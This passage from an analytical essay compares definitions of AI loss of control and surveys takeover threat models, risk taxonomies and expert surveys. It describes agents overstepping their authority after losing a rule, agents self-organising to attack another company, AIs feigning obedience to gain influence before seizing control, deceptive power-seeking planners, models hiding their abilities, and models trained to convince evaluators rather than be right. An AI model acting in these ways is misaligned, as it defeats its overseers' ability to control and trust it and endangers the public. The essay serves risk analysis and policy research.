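Violations could still occur with the limits restored, even though none occurred in 250 runs. If the true rate were 1%, that many independent runs would contain no violations about 8% of the time. The researchers also chose what the summaries omitted, so the results don't show how often real summaries lose such limits. But the experiment is good evidence that an agent can overstep its authority just by losing track of a rule, without acquiring a new goal or meeting an attacker.

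Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. They acknowledge that this could happen with an AI that is merely unpredictable and doesn't seek power, but they leave such cases out of their review because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from. After examining 19 studies, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. That judgement applies only to power-seeking AI, so it isn't evidence either way about cascades or malfunctions.

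Barrett and colleagues come closest to covering disasters without a planner. They use a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson, which treats an organisation and its machines as a set of controllers, sensors and controlled processes, and counts any move outside safe limits as a loss of control. Such a system could become dangerous even if each AI in it worked exactly as its developers trained it to. So far, however, they have worked out their framework only for a simple system with one controller, leaving systems with many agents or no single controller for later.

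### Four cases

The program that sold E-minis in the Flash Crash followed one fixed rule, so it would fall outside any definition that requires general-purpose AI. To make the comparison fair, suppose that all the systems in the following cases run on large general-purpose models:

- In a market crash, AI agents trade within their permissions, all sell at once, and an exchange halts the fall within minutes.
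- In a war begun by malfunction, an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and missiles launch automatically.
- In a design built in good faith, a user asks for a garage fusion generator and publishes the answer, which other people turn into bombs.
- In the last case, agents organise themselves and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The table shows which of them count as loss of control.

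| Definition | Market crash | War begun by malfunction | Design built in good faith | Agents that organise themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Disputed | No | No |
| European Commission's Code | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| California Legislature's SB 53 | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAND | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
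| Chin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

The war is the most disputed case. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear what has escaped control. Nobody can recall the missiles, but they aren't AI systems, and the operators could still switch off the warning system a minute after the launch, though that wouldn't save anyone. The report's definition of loss of control could cover this case, but the chapter's list of necessary abilities suggests it doesn't count, because a faulty detector doesn't evade oversight or make plans.

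Under the European Commission's Code, the dispute turns on the word "reliably". People who can shut a system down on most days, but not in the few minutes before it launches, have arguably lost the ability to do so reliably. The opposite view is that they gave up that ability on purpose when they automated the launch. (The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the answer would probably create no legal duty.)

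SB 53's clause on loss of control requires death or injury, which a war would certainly cause. But the law doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that the model merely made a mistake. The law also leaves unclear whether the clause covers an American weapon, because the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government appears in the definition of catastrophic risk and not in the clause itself.

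Whether the launch counts as a loss of control under Ying and colleagues' test depends on what the government authorised. If it ordered a launch whenever the system reported an attack, the launch was authorised and nobody lost control. If it ordered a launch only in response to a real attack, the launch was a violation. The people who wrote the order may never have considered the difference.

Both disputes about the market crash arise because each agent followed its instructions and only the combined result was unpredictable. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers unpredictable and harmful behaviour by "an artificial intelligence system", which a court could take to mean one agent or the whole network. RAND's wording leaves unclear whether oversight has failed if it constrains every agent but not their joint effect.

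The self-organising agents do not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control within days at bearable cost. They also fall outside SB 53's clause, because nobody was hurt. They do count under the European Commission's Code, because OpenAI could stop their runs but could not reliably direct them.

None of the official definitions covers the fusion generator, because the model answered a question and then stopped, although the generator might eventually kill more people than the market crash or the agents. Other rules may cover it, since both the Code and SB 53 deal with nuclear weapons separately. The Code covers nuclear "attacks or accidents", so it can apply even if the user meant no harm. SB 53 covers expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon, and a lawyer could dispute whether designing a generator counts.

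### Whether an obedient system can be misaligned

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what somebody wants, so it depends on whose wishes count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows these to be the wishes of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Trading agents that follow their owners' instructions and crash a market are aligned with their owners, but arguably not with everyone else. If any serious harm to society counts as misalignment, every AI catastrophe involves misalignment by definition, and saying so is uninformative.

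An obedient system can be misaligned even if it serves only one person, when the instruction doesn't match what that person wants. In one experiment that the report describes, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. The systems pursued the target that the researchers had set, which was the wrong one.

Uuk and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a system takes orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control, it does what it thinks people would approve of without waiting for orders. Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is unsafe. A literal system might, for instance, carry out the power-station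 plan that cuts off hospitals. But the more a system interprets what people want, the harder it is to predict, so people give up some control to gain one kind of safety.

By this standard, the fusion design matched the user's words but probably not the user's intention, because someone who wants clean power for everyone would also want to hear about the bomb. The faulty detector doesn't pursue anything, so its failure is a malfunction rather than a misalignment. The agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment are somewhere in between, because they kept the right objective but lost the limits on how to pursue it.

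Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable, while a misaligned one might still be controllable with enough safeguards. This is plausible for one system but doesn't extend to many systems with different developers. Every agent in the market crash could be perfectly aligned with its own developer and owner, and still nobody would control the price. Solving alignment for each system would prevent some but not all of the disasters in this table.

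### Accident, misuse and structure

An older scheme divides AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses the system to do harm, and accident, where the system does harm that nobody wanted. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person behaves badly or a machine fails. They added a third category, structural risk, for harm that comes from the situation in which people build and use the technology.

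One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The crash looks like an accident, but Uber's engineers had disabled the emergency braking, and competition with other companies gave them a reason to want a smooth ride. A better sensor would have fixed the last step in the chain of causes but left the competitive pressure in place. Critch likewise treats the flash wars he describes as both accidents and structural risks.

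Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort risks by human responsibility in *TASRA* (2023), and none of their six types requires the AI to have a goal. The types are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than the AI's makers expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference to side effects, weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states.

The market crash fits "diffusion of responsibility", since many companies contributed to it and none caused it alone. The self-organising agents fit "bigger than expected", because OpenAI meant its test to have no effect outside the company. The fusion generator fits "worse than expected", because its designer hoped for a large, beneficial effect. The war is harder to place, because a state made the AI part of a weapon but did so to prevent such a war.

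A disaster's type can also depend on what people knew beforehand. If another company read what OpenAI's agents had done and ran the same test next year without precautions, a resulting disaster would be closer to "wilful indifference" than to "bigger than expected".

In a 2023 essay, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound like bad luck, when developers may release a system they know to be dangerous because they fear that a rival will do so first. Such a disaster isn't misuse, because nobody wants the harm, but "accident" understates the developers' responsibility for choosing the risk.

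Krueger's objection is strong for risks that developers have discussed for years. It is weaker for an error that nobody had noticed, like CrowdStrike's, although the company could still have released its files in stages. "Accident" is still useful for saying that no one intended the harm, but it doesn't mean that the harm was unforeseeable or that no one was to blame.

### What the label changes in an emergency

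*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides recoverable losses of control into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones. The accidental ones include cascades resembling flash crashes, in which systems interact too fast for people to intervene, and gradual dependence on AI, which Krueger would probably hesitate to call an accident.

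Each kind needs its own response. For a cascade, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that allow a quick restart once people have found the fault. For an adversary, he recommends increasingly severe measures that stay in force until people confirm that the threat is gone. The most severe include shutting down power and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

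Mislabelling either blackout could be disastrous. If operators treated the planned one as a cascade, they would reconnect the grid and give the hostile system another chance. If they treated the unplanned one as an attack, they might keep the power off for weeks while they searched for an enemy that didn't exist. They may not be able to tell which it is. Gruetzemacher expects that complex networks of AI could behave like an adversary without any strategic intent.

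The right label may also change during an emergency. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI first looked like an ordinary overload, so restarting from a fresh copy was sensible, but within days it had become an organised attack. Whichever label was right, a better response would have been a circuit breaker that also preserved records and limited what the agents could do after the restart.

### Reporting and liability

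The European Commission's Code sets reporting deadlines by the harm done, so the same deadline applies whether a cascade or a rogue AI caused it. Developers who sign the Code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time runs from when they learn that their model was involved, even indirectly.

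The word "irreversible" matters more. If a general-purpose model had helped cause the Iberian blackout, its developer could have argued that the two-day deadline didn't apply because the power was back within a day. The developer would still have had to file a report within ten days because of the eight reported deaths.

Under the Code, the label matters more before anything goes wrong than afterwards. CSET notes that developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Cascades are not among them. The Code does mention chain reactions as a feature that can make a risk systemic, and interactions with other AI systems as a source of such risks, so a careful developer would consider cascades, though a less careful one could more easily leave them out.

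In California, whether a developer must report an AI disaster can depend on how it is classified. Suppose a frontier model helps to run a hospital's equipment, and a fault kills 20 people. If this is a loss of control, the developer must report it within 15 days, because a single death or injury is enough. If it is only a malfunction, it may not be reportable, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The law doesn't define loss of control, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions each year, but the list doesn't include loss of control.

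A market crash would be even less likely to count, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of shares. The law also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model contributed materially. That seems fair to a developer whose model played a trivial part, but in a cascade with a hundred participants, every developer might correctly say that its model played only a trivial part.

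Liability raises a similar difficulty. A careless company can normally be made to pay damages for an accident, so victims may have a remedy even if no agent planned the disaster. Proving who caused what is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it may be hard to identify when and how a failure happened among several agents. If one hostile AI caused the harm, its owner would at least be an obvious target for a claim.

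### Research priorities

The label also affects which problems researchers study and under what heading. Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers list loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development as one policy area, and AI agents in the economy as another. They put research on models that hide their abilities in the first area and tests of how several agents behave together in the second, where the stated concern is that unreliable agents are slowing adoption. A funder who cares only about catastrophe might therefore overlook the multi-agent tests, which are the work most relevant to cascades.

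Uuk and colleagues leave out AI that doesn't seek power, which may have a similar effect. They advise regulators to give risks attention in proportion to the evidence, which is reasonable as long as researchers look for evidence of each kind of risk, but they will find little for a risk that every review excludes.

Some precautions can be taken without settling the definition. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where a company uses an AI system and what tools and permissions the system has, because these are easier to assess than its hidden goals. A grid program that can't disconnect more than a few lines without approval is less dangerous whether it is hostile, faulty or reacting to neighbouring systems. Such limits don't help in the fusion generator case, because the model needs only permission to answer the question.

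## Why takeover stories feature a planner

It is common to leave out AI that doesn't seek power, as Uuk and colleagues do. In the scenarios AI safety researchers discuss most, nearly every disaster involves AI that makes long-term plans. In many of these scenarios, though, several AIs plan separately and none is in charge.

### Seven takeover scenarios

Seven takeover scenarios were prominent by 2021. One of them, "Brain in a box", is the story most people remember from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Christiano wrote three of the others, Critch wrote two, and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one.

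| Scenario | AI progress | Which AIs take control | Do they act as one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One AI that quickly surpasses people at everything | Yes |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden | Several AIs, each running an industry | Only when they divide up the planet |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One of many AIs, after it pulls ahead of the rest | Yes |
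| Production web (Critch) | Gradual | Many AIs that maximise production | No |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs that pursue easily measured targets | No |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs that make the world look good to people | Unclear |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs that have learned to seek influence | Only if they can cooperate |

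All seven involve highly agentic AIs, but only two end with a single AI in control.

In part 2 of "What failure looks like", AI progress is gradual but the disaster is sudden. AIs spread through the economy for years and behave well, because obedience is the best way to gain influence while people are in charge. Then, during a war or some other crisis, one AI does something catastrophic. This puts other AIs in unfamiliar situations where they fail too, so the disaster spreads quickly. People never regain control, because the AIs are pursuing influence. The chain of failures resembles the unplanned blackout, but *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey of such scenarios, notes that an AI "fails" here by intentionally doing something people don't want.

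Different assumptions can produce disasters that look less planned. If armies hand command to AIs that serve their own governments faithfully but misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, those AIs could commit themselves to wars that no government wants. If the AIs never developed large-scale goals, there might be only unorganised breakdowns and no takeover. Researchers have written far less about that possibility.

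### DeepMind's review of threat models

A threat model is an account of how a system could cause harm. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, by some of DeepMind's safety researchers, sorts the best-known threat models by technical cause and by the path to disaster. *Threat Model Literature Review* accompanies it.

They considered two technical causes. In specification gaming, the feedback in training rewards the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is good but the AI learns a goal that only happens to fit that feedback, as with the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Either cause can lead to disaster through an AI that seeks power, or through complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

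Eight of the ten threat models in the review involve an AI that seeks power. The two exceptions are Critch's production web and part 1 of "What failure looks like", and in both the cause is bad feedback. DeepMind found no account of misgeneralised goals causing a disaster through interacting systems, and marked the gap with question marks. It said it had not analysed interacting systems very much, and that disasters involving them could have other technical causes. The unplanned blackout has such a cause, since it starts with a faulty update and none of its programs has learned a wrong goal.

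The team also asked which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe if misaligned AI had already caused one. It chose a misaligned consequentialist, an AI that compares the expected results of its plans and picks the best by a standard its makers didn't intend. Such an AI seeks power and deceives people about its aims. Because the question assumes misalignment, the answer isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is without it.

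A reader commenting on the post objected that training on human approval already rewards AI for deceiving people, whether or not it seeks power. The reader asked why the story needed a scheming planner, since a disaster story with fewer assumptions should be more probable. A co-author replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone prevent it. In the co-author's view, a useful story accounts for much of the probability of disaster and suggests where to intervene. For example, if an AI has worked out that deceiving people would serve its purpose, researchers can try to find that reasoning inside it.

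The same author guessed that a catastrophe from misalignment was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. That is one person's estimate, but the reply also gives a practical reason to study planners that would apply even if the odds were much closer.

### Lowering the AI's competence

More recent work still mostly features a planner. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), criticises well-known scenarios, including the widely read *AI 2027*, for assuming too much competence. These scenarios repeatedly feature AIs that hide behind normal behaviour, copy themselves, and wipe people out with biological weapons or nanotechnology. The essay instead explores whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe because people respond badly.

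Much of the evidence comes from failures that nobody planned. OpenAI once had a runaway optimisation loop that involved no planner, when a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so training pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

But in the essay's main example, AIs work with human sympathisers on a supervirus, partly in public, and nobody who could stop them does. These AIs are less capable than those in *AI 2027*, but they still have goals and make plans. Some of the essay's shorter examples need no planner. In one, a company leaves out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

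A reader of the essay described a scenario closer to an unplanned disaster, in which AIs become good at hacking but remain bad at writing secure code. As a result, the internet fills with viruses, scams and worthless research until it is almost unusable. Chip production mostly stops, and people go back to paper and ink. The damage is enormous and hard to clean up, but people survive it.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk about artificial general intelligence, broadens the idea of a planner in another way. It proposes studying "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to grab power by illegitimate means. The term covers terrorists and law-breaking companies as well as rogue AIs, but not a dozen utilities whose software fails at the same time, because none of them is trying to grab power.

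### What the surveys asked

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
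- Several AIs learn by accident to seek influence, and people go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- People fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and their deliberate actions cause the catastrophe.
- Somebody intentionally misuses AI outside such a war.

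The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and the option for other scenarios had a median of 20%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50%. But individual answers varied widely, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

None of the five scenarios is an unintended cascade. Critch's automatic war doesn't fit the war option, because a malfunction causes the launch rather than anyone's deliberate action at the time. A respondent who feared such a war would have had to choose "other".

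The 20% is still a poor estimate of the risk from unplanned disasters. Some respondents used "other" for variations on the named scenarios. The survey also counted any catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently, which could include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to include such cases. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had never been made public.

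A larger study covers more kinds of risk but doesn't separate planned from unplanned harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated only risks they knew about, so some ratings come from as few as 34 people.

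The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The study's definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI or a failure in the system, so an expert who feared a hostile superintelligence could have given the same answer as one who feared a faulty program.

"Multi-agent risks" were a separate category. The experts gave all 24 risks, including this one, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with cost-effective precautions. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Ten or eleven attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach that figure, possibly without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

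*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put similar questions to AI models. Its "AI race" option combines accidents in automated warfare with companies replacing their workers and AIs gradually displacing humanity, so a vote for it could mean a disaster that takes an hour or one that takes a century. The models have also presumably learned from the literature on AI risk, so their answers aren't independent evidence of whether that literature has the right emphasis.

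### Takeover by definition

The simplest explanation for the planners in takeover stories is that a takeover requires one by definition. These stories would therefore feature planners no matter how likely other kinds of disaster are.

If that were the whole explanation, unplanned disasters would be common in work that isn't limited to takeover, and they do appear there. The research group AI Impacts lists destructive competition among many agents and cataclysmic accidents caused by using something in error among its scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an earlier classification that has a category for catastrophes with no agency.

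But unplanned disasters often get less attention than planners even outside takeover stories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind name four sources of severe harm from advanced AI: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They then concentrate on technical remedies for the first two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise describes AI with the wrong goals as a more prominent concern in the literature than accidents and misuse. The definition of takeover explains why takeover stories leave out unplanned disasters, but not why researchers develop them less elsewhere.

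The definition may also have affected whether people classify a loss of control as sudden or gradual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "sudden loss of control" as another name for AI takeover and attributes it to a single agent. Its "gradual loss of control" involves many agents whose effects combine unpredictably. Its historical example of sudden loss is the 1973 military coup in Chile. It uses the Flash Crash as its example of gradual loss because automated trading had spread for years beforehand.

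Under that scheme, the planned blackout would count as sudden and the unplanned one as gradual, even though each cut off 900 million people in one night. A reader who looked only under "sudden" would find no disasters caused by many systems failing together.

### Making the harm permanent

Another explanation is that writers want to describe irrecoverable harm, so they have to say why people wouldn't repair the damage. A planner that keeps defeating the repairs is an obvious answer.

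The criticisms in *Threat Model Literature Review* support this. The review considers a version of part 1 of "What failure looks like" in which no AI seeks power, and finds it less believable that people couldn't solve the resulting problems. It also reports that commenters on Critch's production web thought the danger would no longer be existential if each AI did what its owner wanted. The story about the unusable internet fits too, because it has no planner and people survive.

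If this explanation is right, planners should matter less when the question is about large harm rather than permanent harm. The surveys offer weak support for this. In the 2020 survey, which asked about existential catastrophe, the median respondent gave half the probability to misaligned AI. The Delphi study, which set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths, estimated about a 17% chance that misalignment would cause one, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But the two studies asked different people different questions, and 17% is still high. Central bankers and grid engineers provide better support, because they study damage that people can usually repair and worry a good deal about herding and cascades.

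If stories about recoverable disasters had planners just as often, that would be evidence against this explanation. If the explanation is correct, takeover stories are a useful guide to how harm might become permanent, but a poor guide to fast catastrophes in general, most of which people could recover from.

### Planners are easier to reason about

A planner also lets a writer leave out the details of how a takeover would happen. We can be confident that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. If power is useful for most goals, we can expect a powerful AI to seek it without knowing what it wants or how it would succeed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically present it as the default result of building a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps.

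A cascade depends on which systems share a supplier, what makes each one shut down and how quickly people notice. *Threat Model Literature Review* says part 2 of "What failure looks like" doesn't specify which systems people have automated or how they go wrong, which makes the cascade's likelihood hard to judge. Perrow's work suggests this difficulty is unavoidable. If a writer could list every step of an accident in advance, engineers could probably prevent that accident, and the one that eventually happened would be different.

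Any particular cascade story looks improbable. If a cascade needs ten things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the story has about one chance in a thousand of coming true. But if there were 500 such stories, all independent, the chance that at least one would come true is about 39%. Someone who judged them one at a time would reject them all. A planner story avoids this problem because the AI can choose whichever route works, so the writer doesn't have to commit to one.

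Thorstad and Tarsney have both raised doubts about instrumental convergence, so planners may be less predictable than this explanation suggests. We can also reason about cascades in general terms, using loop gain and branching ratios, but somebody has to measure those first. If a lack of measurements is the main obstacle, we should see researchers write more detailed cascade scenarios as companies publish more about their failures. If they had the data and still wrote mostly about planners, this explanation would look weaker.

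It also implies that the shortage of cascade stories is poor evidence that cascades are unlikely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that slowly accumulate. That is only one opinion, but such harms are hard to turn into a scenario with definite steps.

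### Stories need characters

Readers may also find a villain easier to follow than a faulty update, although a story can hold their attention without one, as Perrow's account of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* does with a tanker, a wreck and an oil leak. Any preference for villains probably affects which scenarios become famous more than which ones researchers take seriously, since researchers still discuss the production web, which has no main character. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* suggests that many of the famous stories were written to persuade sceptics who expect people to respond competently, which would explain why the AI in them is so clever.
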